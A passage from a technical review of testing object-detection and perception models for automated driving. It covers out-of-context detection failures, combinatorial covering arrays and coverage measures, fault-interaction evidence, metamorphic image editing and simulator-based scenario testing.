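| Deformable DETR | 90% |

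These increases are relative, so a rise of 150% would take a detector from missing 10 objects in every hundred to missing 25. Results did not improve steadily with newer designs. Faster R-CNN, from 2015, did worst, but Deformable DETR, which did best, is older than the three detectors that ranked between them.

False detections fell by 33% to 61%, which means that the detectors mostly produced no detection instead of a wrong one. On the backgrounds that suited the object least, the share of objects with a candidate box of any confidence dropped by 22.5%. Where a box existed, its confidence was only 3.3% lower. A developer therefore can't recover most of the missed objects by accepting less confident detections.

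Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that the share of objects with a candidate box fell by only 3.6% on backgrounds with a middling fit, although they had pasted these objects in the same way as the others. The artefacts from pasting therefore have little effect on their own, unless cut-outs blend worse into some backgrounds than others. Different blending methods gave the same trends. In unedited photographs, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the most unusual settings than in middling ones.

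Oddly, the detectors also missed 8% to 23% more objects in the most usual settings. The researchers suggest that detectors learn a narrow set of conditions, such as scale and lighting, and do worse when a scene only partly matches them. Another possible explanation is that very typical scenes, such as a full kitchen, are more crowded.

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, asked how much it matters which other objects are in the picture. They rated each pair of object types by how often the two share a photograph compared with chance. If p(a) and p(b) are the shares of photographs that contain each type and p(a, b) is the share that contains both, the rating is

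log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b).

The rating runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (together as often as chance) to 1 (always together). Toasters, for instance, tend to appear with microwaves but not with cars. If two types of object each appear in 10% of photographs, their rating is 0.54 when both appear in 5% of all photographs and −0.33 when both appear in 0.1%.

On real photographs, every model they compared in this way scored lower when the object had unusual company:

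| Model | Gap between usual and unusual company (points) |
|---|---|
| Co-DINO detector, smaller version | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO detector, larger version | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts | 6.3 |
| DINOv3, trained without labels | 8.6 |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion pairs | 11.0 |

Scoring differs between model families, so only comparisons within a family are reliable. The larger Co-DINO model had a smaller gap, but five times as much training data did not help OpenCLIP.

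Real photographs can't show pairs of objects that never occur together, so Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 realistic scenes. A version of DINOv3 fine-tuned on COCO scored 88.6 on objects shown with four others that usually accompany them and 48.0 when the four were unusual. The smaller Co-DINO scored 85.5 and 77.3. LLaVA-OneVision, a model that can answer questions about images, had smaller gaps between the usual and unusual scenes, and these gaps did not grow as accompanying objects were added.

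Human volunteers named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in the training photographs. DINOv3's accuracy on the same task fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The generator evidently drew the objects well enough for people to recognise them, though flaws that people overlook could still affect a model's accuracy.

Changing the training images can reduce the effect. When the researchers pasted extra objects into them, DINOv3's gap fell from 22.2 points to about zero on the generated scenes, but only from 5.5 to 4.1 on real photographs. Deliberately choosing objects that don't usually appear with those in the image brought the gap on photographs to 3.9. A developer who tested only on the generated scenes would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

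On this evidence, newer models still show the effect, although larger networks and more varied training reduce it. Neither of the 2026 studies tested the largest commercial vision-language models or used road scenes.

### How much context helps

Perception models still have reason to use context. *Context in object detection* (2025), a systematic literature review, lists out-of-context objects as a continuing challenge but also reports that context helps detectors. It helps most when the object itself provides little visual information. For the smallest objects in the tests by Bomatter and colleagues, people were right 56.0% of the time with the normal scene visible and 10.1% with minimal context. Faster R-CNN scored 24.9% and 7.2%. For the largest objects, its scores were much closer, at 71.5% and 64.6%. A distant pedestrian is small in the image, so a car that ignored the surrounding road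 and pavement would probably detect the pedestrian later.

Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues*, built COCO-OOC, a set of 106,036 edited photographs. In 72,137 of them an object is in the wrong kind of place, such as a bus indoors or a microwave outdoors, and in the other 33,899 an object is two to five times its original size. Adding an explicit context module to their network raised its accuracy on objects in their normal context from 77% to 98%, but lowered its accuracy on out-of-context objects from 69% to 30%. An ordinary test set contains almost no out-of-context objects, so testing on one would show a large improvement and miss the loss.

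Acharya and colleagues wanted that second number to be low. Their system compares what an object looks like by itself with what its surroundings suggest, and treats disagreement as a sign that something is out of place. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) similarly uses unusual groups of objects to recognise images unlike the training data. In a car, such a warning could be a reason to slow down, but the object has to be found first. Acharya's system scored 0.98 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when it received the correct boxes and labels, and 0.77 when it had to rely on a detector's boxes. Because the detectors in *ContextShift* mostly reported nothing, a system of this kind would often have no object to check.

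A model can also weigh the two sources of evidence. CRTNet makes one prediction from the object alone and another that includes the scene, and combines them as

p × (object alone) + (1 − p) × (object and scene),

where p is the network's confidence in the first prediction. A clear view of the object then overrides the scene. This is close to what a person would want from the system, but it did not remove the problem, as CRTNet's large drop on clashing scenes shows.

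### A cause without a frequency

These experiments can identify why a detector fails. If a detector finds an object in one image but misses it in another that differs only in the background, the background caused the miss, unless the image editing did. Recorded driving cannot show the cause as clearly, because real scenes differ in many ways at once. For an approval authority, a matched pair of images is good evidence that a particular weakness exists, and it indicates what kind of training data might fix it.

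The experiments can't show how often the weakness matters on the road, which depends on the miss rate for each combination multiplied by how often vehicles meet it. Suppose a detector misses 30% of the people in some unusual combination in the laboratory. At that rate on the road, it would miss 300 people per million kilometres if cars met the combination once every 1,000 kilometres, but only about one person every 3.3 million kilometres if they met it once every million kilometres.

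Even the 30% would be uncertain, because it would apply to one set of edited images. The published figures come mostly from everyday photographs and household scenes. They also cover single frames from one camera, without the other sensors or tracking that a vehicle may have.

These experiments also test only some of the possible combinations. Rosenfeld and colleagues picked pairs of photographs at random, and COCO-OOC contains six kinds of misplaced object that its makers thought of. Both approaches can show that a detector has a problem with unusual surroundings, but they give no assurance about untested combinations.

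## Building a test suite that covers combinations

Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software engineering, requires a test suite to contain every combination of scene attributes up to a chosen size, instead of relying on hand-picked scenes. The tester no longer has to guess which combinations are dangerous, but still has to choose the attributes that describe a scene, and the suite can contain only combinations of those attributes.

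### From a description of the road to a set of tests

The method has five steps:

1. Write a domain model, which lists the attributes and their possible values.
2. State the forbidden combinations, such as snow at 30 °C.
3. Choose the strength t, which is the size of the combinations that the suite must contain.
4. Compute a covering array, a table in which each row gives every attribute a value and every allowed t-way combination appears in at least one row.
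5. Turn each row into a test by rendering, staging or finding a matching image, and record which objects the model should report.

An attribute on a continuous scale needs cutting into ranges. Distance might become "under 20 metres", "20 to 50 metres" and "over 50 metres".

Testers have to specify forbidden combinations before computing the test suite. If they delete an impossible row afterwards, the suite may lose the only row that contained some ordinary pair. Forbidden combinations are also left out of the coverage calculation, so the coverage figure does not show when a rule is too broad. For example, if a tester forbids pedestrians on motorways because the law does, the suite can reach 100% coverage without a single test of a driver who has climbed out of a broken-down car.

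According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the number of rows in a covering array is roughly proportional to v^t × log n, where n is the number of attributes, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number of attributes in each combination to be covered. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 full scenes and 960 triples, but 13 rows cover all the triples. With 34 such attributes there are 17 billion full scenes, but 33 rows are enough to cover the triples. Adding attributes therefore adds few rows, but raising t by one multiplies the number of rows by about v, so the array soon becomes large.

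### Building the table one attribute at a time

Finding the smallest table is a hard optimisation problem, so many tools use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice at each step and never revises it. One of the best known is *IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues, 2007). It starts with every combination of values for the first t attributes, then adds the other attributes one by one. For each new attribute, it goes through the existing rows in order and gives each the value that covers the most missing combinations (horizontal growth). If any are still missing after the last row, it adds rows to cover them (vertical growth).

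Three yes-or-no attributes are enough to try this by hand. Let the first digit show whether a person is pushing a bicycle, the second whether it is dark, and the third whether the person is away from a crossing, with 1 for yes. There are three ways to choose two attributes and four patterns for each, which makes twelve pairs. For pairwise coverage (t = 2), the algorithm begins with all four patterns of bicycle and darkness, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and then adds the third digit:

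- For 00, either digit covers two new pairs. Breaking the tie with 0 gives 000.
- For 01, a 0 would cover one new pair and a 1 covers two, so the row becomes 011.
- For 10, a 1 again covers two new pairs and a 0 only one, which gives 101.
- For 11, a 1 would cover nothing new and a 0 covers two pairs, which gives 110.

These four rows contain all twelve pairs, so there is no need for vertical growth. But none of them is 111, a person pushing a bicycle in the dark away from a crossing, even though the suite tests each pair of those conditions.

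If the tie in the first row had been broken the other way, the same procedure would have produced 001, 010, 100 and 111. This suite also contains every pair, as the table shows, and it does include the dangerous scene.

| Attributes compared | Patterns in 000, 011, 101, 110 | Patterns in 001, 010, 100, 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and darkness | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| Bicycle and crossing | 00, 01, 11, 10 | 01, 00, 10, 11 |
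| Darkness and crossing | 00, 11, 01, 10 | 01, 10, 00, 11 |

An arbitrary tie-break decides whether a suite with full pairwise coverage contains the combination from the 2018 crash in Tempe. An authority that knows only that a suite covers 100% of pairs can't tell whether the suite includes that combination. It would have to ask for coverage of all triples (t = 3) or for that particular triple, which adds one row.

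Larger tables usually do need vertical growth. Lei and colleagues work through a 3-way example with three two-valued attributes and a fourth that has three values. The first three attributes give eight rows. The fourth brings 36 new triples, and horizontal growth covers 24 of them, three per row. Vertical growth then adds six rows to cover the remaining 12, for a total of 14. Any suite would need at least 12 rows, because two of the two-valued attributes and the three-valued one have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) presents a later version of the algorithm that orders the missing combinations better and needs fewer tests for many real systems.

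IPOG takes the attributes in any order, and a different order can give a different table with the same coverage. An authority could reorder the attributes to generate new rows from a domain model the manufacturer already knows, which would make it harder to train a perception model for the exact tests.

### Measuring a suite that is incomplete

Many suites grow out of existing tests and contain only some of the combinations. Their combination coverage is

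number of allowed t-way combinations in the suite ÷ number of allowed t-way combinations.

If nothing is forbidden, the denominator is C(n, t) × v^t.

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) gives an example with four yes-or-no attributes and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. These tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, so coverage is 79%. The paper also defines a stricter measure, which counts a pair of attributes only if all four combinations of their values occur. Two of the six pairs of attributes meet this condition, so coverage by this measure is 33%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the manufacturer states which measure it used.

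The same researchers calculated how many combinations a tester covers by starting from an ordinary scene and changing one attribute at a time. In the bicycle example, this plan gives the tests 000, 100, 010 and 001, which contain nine of the twelve pairs. The share of pairs covered is 75% for any number of yes-or-no attributes. For combinations of t attributes with v values each, the share is (1 + t(v − 1)) / v^t, so with four values per attribute the plan covers 44% of pairs and 16% of triples. The missing combinations are all those with two or more unusual values, so the plan leaves out exactly the tests that could reveal a compositional failure.

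### Suites for pedestrians, roads and existing datasets

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied the method to perception at Bosch, a car-parts manufacturer. Their first domain model describes a simulated scene from the pedestrian tests of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. A child crosses the road at an intersection in front of the vehicle, and the model varies ten attributes around that event:

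| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Road surface (such as dry, wet or icy) | 5 |
| Time of day (morning, day, evening, night) | 4 |
| Sky (such as cloudy or clear) | 3 |
| Type of movement (pedestrian, jogger, cyclist) | 3 |
| Haze or fog, rain, reflections on the road, shadows on the road, adult or child, contrast with the background | 2 each |

These values make 11,520 scenes. A rule that wet and icy roads always show reflections removes 2,304 of them and leaves 9,216. PICT, an open-source tool, then generated suites of different strengths in at most 11 seconds each:

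| Strength t | Combinations to cover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |
| 6 | 60,704 | 1,224 |
| 8 | 75,424 | 4,393 |

The pairwise suite is close to the minimum size. Five road surfaces and four times of day make 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them, so any pairwise suite needs at least 20 tests. At t = 8, the suite is nearly half the size of the full set of scenes, so the method saves little.

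The researchers compared this with tests drawn at random. Random sets of 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average, sets of 50 missed about three, and sets of 100 usually covered every pair. The researchers used random sampling to imitate untargeted driving, but ordinary driving would probably miss more pairs, because icy nights are much rarer than dry afternoons.

A new suite can include existing tests. Eight scenes the team already had covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and PICT covered the rest by adding 15 scenes. The resulting suite had only two more scenes than one built from scratch.

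The domain model has a gap that no value of t can fill. It includes "pedestrian", "jogger" and "cyclist" but has no value for a person pushing a bicycle, and because the location is fixed, it has no attribute for distance from a crossing. Even all 9,216 scenes would omit the combination from Tempe. The method in general has this limit, because full coverage includes only combinations of the listed attributes and their values, and an engineer has to write that list before knowing which attributes matter.

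Attributes can be added to the list later with few extra tests. In a further experiment, Gladisch and colleagues described roads and lanes with 15 attributes, which gave 1.8 trillion possible configurations and 6,604 pairs. PICT covered the pairs in 420 tests. Adding road friction, with four values, raised the number of pairs to 7,088, but 420 tests were still enough because the new values fit into the existing tests. Covering the new pairs took 63 more tests if all the old ones had used normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random. It is therefore worth varying a property in the tests even before anyone suspects that it matters.

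They also measured the pairwise coverage of two public driving datasets. These lacked detailed descriptions of each scene, so the team used the pixel labels to treat each type of object as an attribute that was either present in the image or absent.

| Images | Object types | Pairs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training (2,307) | 34 | 2,244 | 89.8% |
| Cityscapes, validation (464) | 34 | 2,244 | 82.9% |
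| A2D2, from Audi (10,557) | 38 | 2,812 | 96.4% |

Thousands of ordinary images did not contain every Cityscapes pair, although thirteen well-chosen ones could in principle. Much of the shortfall is harmless because three labels, including the one for the camera car itself, never change from one training image to the next. They account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs.

The covered pairs also call for equal caution, because an image counts as containing "person and bicycle" whether the person is pushing the bicycle or standing across the street from it. The labels also don't record darkness. The images could therefore have 96.4% coverage without including any example of a person pushing a bicycle at night.

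### Asking for more images of important conditions

In a covering array, one image is enough to cover a combination. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) lets experts require more. They assign a weight to each value of an attribute, and a combination needs as many images as the product of its weights. If "unlit night" has a weight of 3 and "pedestrian" a weight of 2, the suite needs six images of pedestrians on unlit nights. The weights reflect importance, not the number of images needed to support a statistical claim.

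This requirement could not be met in practice for complete scenes, because twenty attributes with three values each make 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 scenes, before any weighting. Cheng and colleagues therefore check only projections. They pick k attributes, ignore the others, and check whether each cell, meaning each combination of the chosen attributes' values, has enough images. For k = 2 there are 190 × 9 = 1,710 cells, and for k = 3 there are 1,140 × 27 = 30,780.

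Written in terms of cells, the k-projection coverage of a dataset is

Σ min(N(c), W(c)) ÷ Σ W(c),

where both sums run over every allowed k-way combination c, N(c) is the number of images that contain c, and W(c) is the product of its weights. Taking the smaller of N(c) and W(c) means that surplus images of one combination can't make up for a shortage of another. When every weight is 1, the formula gives ordinary combination coverage.

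The researchers illustrate this with six data points and three attributes, each with three possible values and a weight of 2. Three of the points share one description, two share another and the last has its own. The three descriptions have no values in common. For k = 1, full coverage requires 3 × 2 = 6 points per attribute. The dataset provides 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, because only two of the three matching points count, so coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For k = 2, each of the 27 pairs of values requires four points, 108 in total. The six points count once for each of the three pairs of attributes, so coverage is 18/108, or 17%. A dataset can therefore have high coverage of individual attributes but contain very few combinations.

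Projection slows the growth in the number of images needed, while weights increase that number. Full coverage needs at most C(n, k) × v^k × β^k images, where v is the number of values and β is the largest weight. For a fixed k, this bound grows polynomially with n, whereas the number of full scenes grows exponentially. Doubling every weight quadruples the number of images required for pairs. Finding the smallest suite is also difficult. Cheng and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for k = 3, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their prototype, built for a detector of cars ahead, uses integer programming to propose the scenes that would raise coverage most.

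The weights apply only to single values, which is a drawback when testing for compositional failures. An expert can mark darkness as important but can't mark the combination of darkness and a bicycle. If each element of a dangerous combination looks harmless by itself, the product of the weights will be low and the suite will contain few images of that combination.

### How many inputs a software fault needs

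The choice of t rests on a finding about ordinary programs. Researchers went through reports of real failures and counted how many input conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* collects the results, given here as the cumulative percentage of failures:

| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
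|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Between 3% and 38% of these failures needed three or more conditions, so pairwise testing would have been a poor standard for a safety-critical system even in conventional software. None needed more than six. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) concludes that if no fault in a system needs more than t conditions, testing every t-way combination is as good as testing everything. The paper limits this conclusion to software whose inputs have a small set of discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

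*Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems* (Kuhn, Simos and Kacker, 2019) reports a test of this idea in which the total number of failures was known. A set of 36,626 tests covered every combination of chosen values for a web-browser standard and produced 72 failures. Suites covering all pairs and all triples of values produced 27 failures each. A suite covering all 4-way combinations produced all 72 with 1,818 tests, under 5% of the original number.

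The percentages come from incomplete failure reports. Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were ambiguous, and the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary, so a few of the highest counts may be too high. The reports are also biased towards low counts, because a failure that needs eight conditions may never have happened, or may have happened once without anyone working out why.

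The pattern probably arises from how people write programs. Faulty code often runs only when nested conditions are met. If the conditions are pressure below 10 and volume above 300, any test with both properties will find the fault. Programmers rarely write conditions with many variables. Among 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74.1% involved one variable, 93.7% at most two and 99.3% at most four. The model in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) used the distribution of such conditions and the share of combinations already seen in testing, and it closely reproduced the failure data.

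### Whether neural networks follow the same pattern

A trained network has no line of code that handles the case "dark and away from a crossing". Some common units behave a little like branches, because they output zero when a weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. But each sum mixes many pixels or features, and nobody wrote it to represent a condition on the road. Cheng and colleagues point out that coverage criteria based on a program's branches are either trivial or intractable for networks, depending on the type of unit.

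NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page last updated in June 2026, nevertheless applies the six-condition finding to automated vehicles and suggests testing all 5-way to 7-way combinations. The page also explains that a neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data, rather than on the logic and decisions of conventional software. Kacker and Kuhn's explanation of why so few conditions are enough relies on that logic and those decisions, so it does not apply to neural networks.

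*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) makes a more direct case for covering arrays. The researchers ran a detector on four versions of one scene, changing only the type of vehicle, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers. With one vehicle type and both colours set to blue, the detector found the car and the pedestrian. With both colours changed to white, it missed the car. With a different vehicle type and both colours still white, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. The detector therefore did not simply miss white cars, and the researchers conclude that a method built around combinations suits such detectors.

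This is good evidence that combinations matter, because changing only the vehicle made the pedestrian disappear from the output. It doesn't show that small combinations are enough, because every other attribute stayed fixed across the four images and the errors may also have depended on the light, the distance or the background. Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge that a fault may depend on more than t attributes, and they recommend supplementing covering arrays with other techniques such as random sampling.

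A network could depart from this pattern because small penalties can add up until they cross a threshold. Suppose a detector reports a person when its confidence is at least 50, and its confidence in an easy scene is 100. Pushing a bicycle, darkness and being away from a crossing each take off 20 points. Any two of them leave 60, so the detector finds the person in every pairwise test, but all three leave 40, and it misses the person. If there were ten unfavourable conditions worth 6 points each, the detector would fail only when at least nine occurred together. Each condition takes off the same number of points whether or not the others are present, and there is no reason for the total to cross the threshold at six attributes or fewer.

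The same example suggests that it would be better for the tests to record the confidence, not just a pass or fail. The suite 000, 011, 101 and 110 would give confidences of 100, 60, 60 and 60. If the penalties add, each must be 20, and the tester can predict a confidence of 40 for the untested scene, 111. Recording confidence is closer to the older tradition of designed experiments, where, as Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe it, interactions raise or lower a continuous result, than to software testing, where they change the path through the program.

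The prediction assumes that the penalties add together, which four results can't confirm. There may also be nothing to record, since the detectors Zlotnikov and colleagues tested often produced no candidate box on unsuitable backgrounds. Pairwise tests give little warning that such a detector will fail on the triple.

The two provisos from Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo are a further difficulty, because distance, brightness and posture are continuous and a vehicle tracks objects across a sequence of frames. One passing test also may not clear a combination, because a detector may find one person pushing a bicycle in the dark and miss the next because of a different coat. In ordinary software, one pass is often enough because a tester can assume that a faulty combination fails every time it occurs.

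Some evidence from learned systems supports using covering arrays to look for failures, but it does not establish a size of combination beyond which failures stop. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found, using images of handwritten digits, that combination coverage can help select test sets that stress a model and training sets that make it more robust. In a 2023 comparison on automated driving functions by Klück and colleagues, quoted on the NIST page, 3-way suites found every type of fault in the study, while search-based and random testing did not do so in every experiment.

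CIT4DNN, a method that Dola and colleagues presented in 2024, builds tests from combinations of an image generator's internal variables instead of a hand-written list of attributes. The researchers report that it produces more diverse tests than existing methods and better targets rare inputs that expose faults. It could reach scenes that no engineer thought to describe. But the variables have no agreed meaning, so an authority would find it hard to relate coverage of them to the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive.

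Researchers could settle part of the dispute by repeating the browser experiment on a detector. The pedestrian model from Gladisch and colleagues has 9,216 allowed scenes, about a quarter as many as the browser standard had tests. Running a detector on several images of each scene would show how many attributes its failures involve and what value of t a test suite would have needed to catch them. The results would apply only to that detector and that list of attributes, but they would be measured directly instead of inferred from ordinary software.

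## Experiments with simulated, edited and generated test images

A row in a covering array only describes a scene, such as "pedestrian, pushing a bicycle, unlit night, away from a crossing". To test a perception model, testers have to turn the row into an image and know which objects the model should report. Researchers have done this by altering whole photographs, pasting objects into them, running driving simulators and using image generators.

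All of these methods can give misleading results in two ways. The image may not show what the row describes, so the model's "error" may be a correct answer. Or the image may show the right things but look artificial, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Both problems tend to get worse the more freely a method can create scenes that nobody has photographed.

### Altering the whole photograph

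The simplest method is to brighten, blur or rotate an ordinary photograph. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues used this method to test three neural networks from the Udacity self-driving challenge, a public competition. The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, turn camera frames into a steering angle and do not output a list of objects.

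The researchers first applied 70 changes, one at a time, to each of 19 photographs. The changes were of seven kinds (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and shift), with ten settings each. For each photograph, they kept only the changes that moved every network's steering angle by at most 2.5°, which left 16 to 50 changes. They then combined these in pairwise covering arrays, which gave 2,046 test images.

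Each change that passes this filter is harmless by itself, which provides the neighbouring tests needed to show that a failure is compositional. Combining the changes often caused errors. On one photograph, 29 of 121 combinations caused errors in Autumn and 95 did in Chauffeur. On another, Chauffeur's output stayed within 2.5° of the original in only 16% of tests, compared with 96% for Rambo. However, a single test image can contain up to seven changes, so these failures may require more than two.

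Rotating or shifting a picture of a road may also change the correct steering angle. To allow for this, the researchers also compared the three networks with each other and counted a test as inconsistent if the answers were too far apart:

| Largest difference allowed | Inconsistent tests | Share of 2,046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 1,732 | 85% |
| 5° | 1,186 | 58% |
| 7.5° | 662 | 32% |

These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the networks' answers were on the original photographs. The paper gives those answers for only one photograph, and they already differ by 5.3°. Tests made from that photograph account for 102 of the 1,186 in the middle row, and the changes to it may have had little to do with the networks' disagreement in those tests.

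The filter has a weakness too, because it uses the networks' own outputs to decide which images are valid. If a modest increase in contrast caused one network to make errors, the researchers discarded that change, even if a person could still see the road clearly.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) examines whether results from tests with one or two changes can predict results with three. If the changes act independently, the accuracies multiply, so a model that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. Because changes often interact, TestifAI instead fits a random forest (a statistical model that averages many decision trees) to the measured results.

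Three kinds of change with six levels each, including "none", give 216 settings. One has no change, 15 have one change, 75 have two and 125 have three. The researchers trained the random forest only on the settings with at most two changes, but measured all 216 so that they could check its predictions. They did this for five models, two of them relevant to driving. They tested YOLOv11, an object detector, on 1,000 street images and a traffic-sign classifier on 12,630 images.

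More than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this count includes the settings used for training. In the hardest region, which contained 27 settings where all three changes were moderate to severe, the average estimate was off by up to 10.9 points, worse than the paper's headline figure of less than 7%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen settings gave larger errors.

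This is some of the best evidence that pairwise tests contain information about larger combinations. But the method predicts average accuracy over a set of images and can't identify which images a model will fail on. Arif and colleagues also warn that it can misjudge a model whose failures on three combined changes don't show up in tests with one or two, and they suggest running some 3-way tests as well.

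The researchers used an automatic score, the Kernel Inception Distance, to judge whether the altered images were still realistic. It compares the features that a neural network extracts from the altered images with those from the originals, and a higher score means a larger difference. For the street images, the researchers judged by eye that images scoring up to about 0.06 were generally acceptable. One image with four changes scored about 0.04, while another with three changes but the same total severity scored about 0.09. In a set of small everyday photographs, however, some images were recognisable and others with the same score were not. Testers can use the score to sort thousands of images, but a person still has to set the limit and check the cases near it.

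Testing a new arrangement of objects, such as a pedestrian holding a bicycle, requires changing what is in the image. Adjusting blur or brightness only degrades the image or changes its lighting.

### Adding an object to a photograph

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, built a tool called MetaOD that pastes an extra object into a photograph without covering any object the detector had found. Its rule is that the detector must still report everything it reported before. If D(i) is the list of detections for the original image i, and D(i′) is the list for the edited image i′, the rule is

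D(i′) − (the added object) = D(i).

Metamorphic testing compares a detector's outputs on the original image and the edited one, without checking whether either is correct, so nobody has to label the images. A bounding box may move slightly between the two images as long as its old and new positions overlap enough.

MetaOD cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs and kept the largest 10%. For each of 500 other photographs, it picked objects of the same types as those already there, preferring ones that looked similar, and scaled them to match. In a pilot test on 14,850 images, pasting an object close to an existing one caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions. The tool therefore first pastes an object near an existing one. When it finds an error, it moves the pasted object towards the centre of the group to look for more.

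The main test covered eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. Of 292,206 edited images, 38,345 (13.1%) broke the rule, with rates for individual detectors from 10.5% to 15.6%. The researchers examined failures by hand and found only missed objects and detections of objects that weren't there. As the pilot shows, these percentages are partly a result of the search for bad positions, so they don't measure how often an extra object would disturb a detector in ordinary scenes.

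The rule also compares the detector's output on the edited image only with its output on the original. The test therefore passes if the detector misses the same pedestrian in both images, and fails if the added object makes a false detection disappear, even though the output has improved.

A tester could use the rule to partly test the Tempe combination by adding a bicycle near a pedestrian and checking that the detector still finds the pedestrian. But MetaOD does not allow overlap, so it can't show the person holding the handlebar. It also doesn't check whether the detector finds the added object, because a badly blended object might be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to the scene. It therefore can't test whether a familiar object is detectable in an unfamiliar place.

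To check that the edited images looked natural, Wang and Su compared the pattern of edges in each one with that of its original. The patterns matched by 98% to 99%, compared with less than 50% for two unrelated photographs. Since almost all of each edited image is the original, such a high match is nearly guaranteed and is little evidence of whether the cut edges around the pasted object look natural.

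Their retraining experiment is more informative, because it used real images to judge the result. They trained a small detector on 900 driving photographs, then continued training in three ways and measured its mean average precision on 100 other photographs:

| Images used for further training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| The original 900 | 9.3 |
| The original 900 and 900 edited images that had caused errors | 10.5 |
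| The original 900 and 900 edited images without such selection | 8.6 |

Training on the errors improved results on real photographs by 1.2 points, which suggests that the errors did not come only from pasting artefacts. The evidence is modest, because there were only 100 test images and the detector was very weak.

### Simulated drives

A simulator builds the scene from three-dimensional models, so the tester knows exactly where every object is and can show a person holding a bicycle. It can also run the scene forward in time to test whether the vehicle brakes. The accuracy of the labels depends on the program that places the objects, and the main threat to the test's validity is the difference between the simulation and the real world.

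Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A program lists the objects, the relations between them and the ranges their properties can take, and the software samples specific scenes that meet this description. For example, a program could require a person with a bicycle 20 to 50 metres ahead, at night and far from any crossing, but leave the clothing, street and exact distance open. This suits combinatorial testing, because one row of a covering array can produce hundreds of different scenes.

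Scenic does not choose which combinations to test. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *ComOpT* that languages like Scenic are better suited to recreating a few known scenarios, such as crashes, than to supporting claims about covering an entire operational design domain. They had an interest in the comparison, since their own tool beat a Scenic-based entry in a 2021 competition. The limitation is still real, but an engineer could address it by using a covering array to generate the Scenic programs.

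ComOpT chooses combinations of road layout, weather, manoeuvre and other attributes so that each new combination covers as many untested pairs of attributes as possible. It then finds a place on the map that fits and runs the scene with specific values. If nothing goes wrong, it adds another vehicle and times its movement to meet the car under test at a chosen point.

The researchers used it on Apollo 6.0, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They generated 15 combinations and ran three versions of each:

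| Scenarios | Total | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 | 39 | 5 |
| With added vehicles | 273 | 243 | 130 |

Most of the problems in the original scenarios were faults such as harsh acceleration or failure to make a simple right turn. Because 39 of the 45 scenarios had problems, common combinations must have failed too, so the results don't show that unusual combinations caused the problems. Adding vehicles raised the share of collisions and near-collisions from 11% to 48%, so most of the dangerous cases came from the deliberate search that followed the combinatorial step. The test itself caused some problems, because the simulator's map did not always match Apollo's.

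ComOpT focuses on planning and control, and the simulator can give those components the list of objects directly. The collisions ComOpT finds are therefore poor evidence about whether a perception model recognises a pedestrian.

### Finding every type of crash

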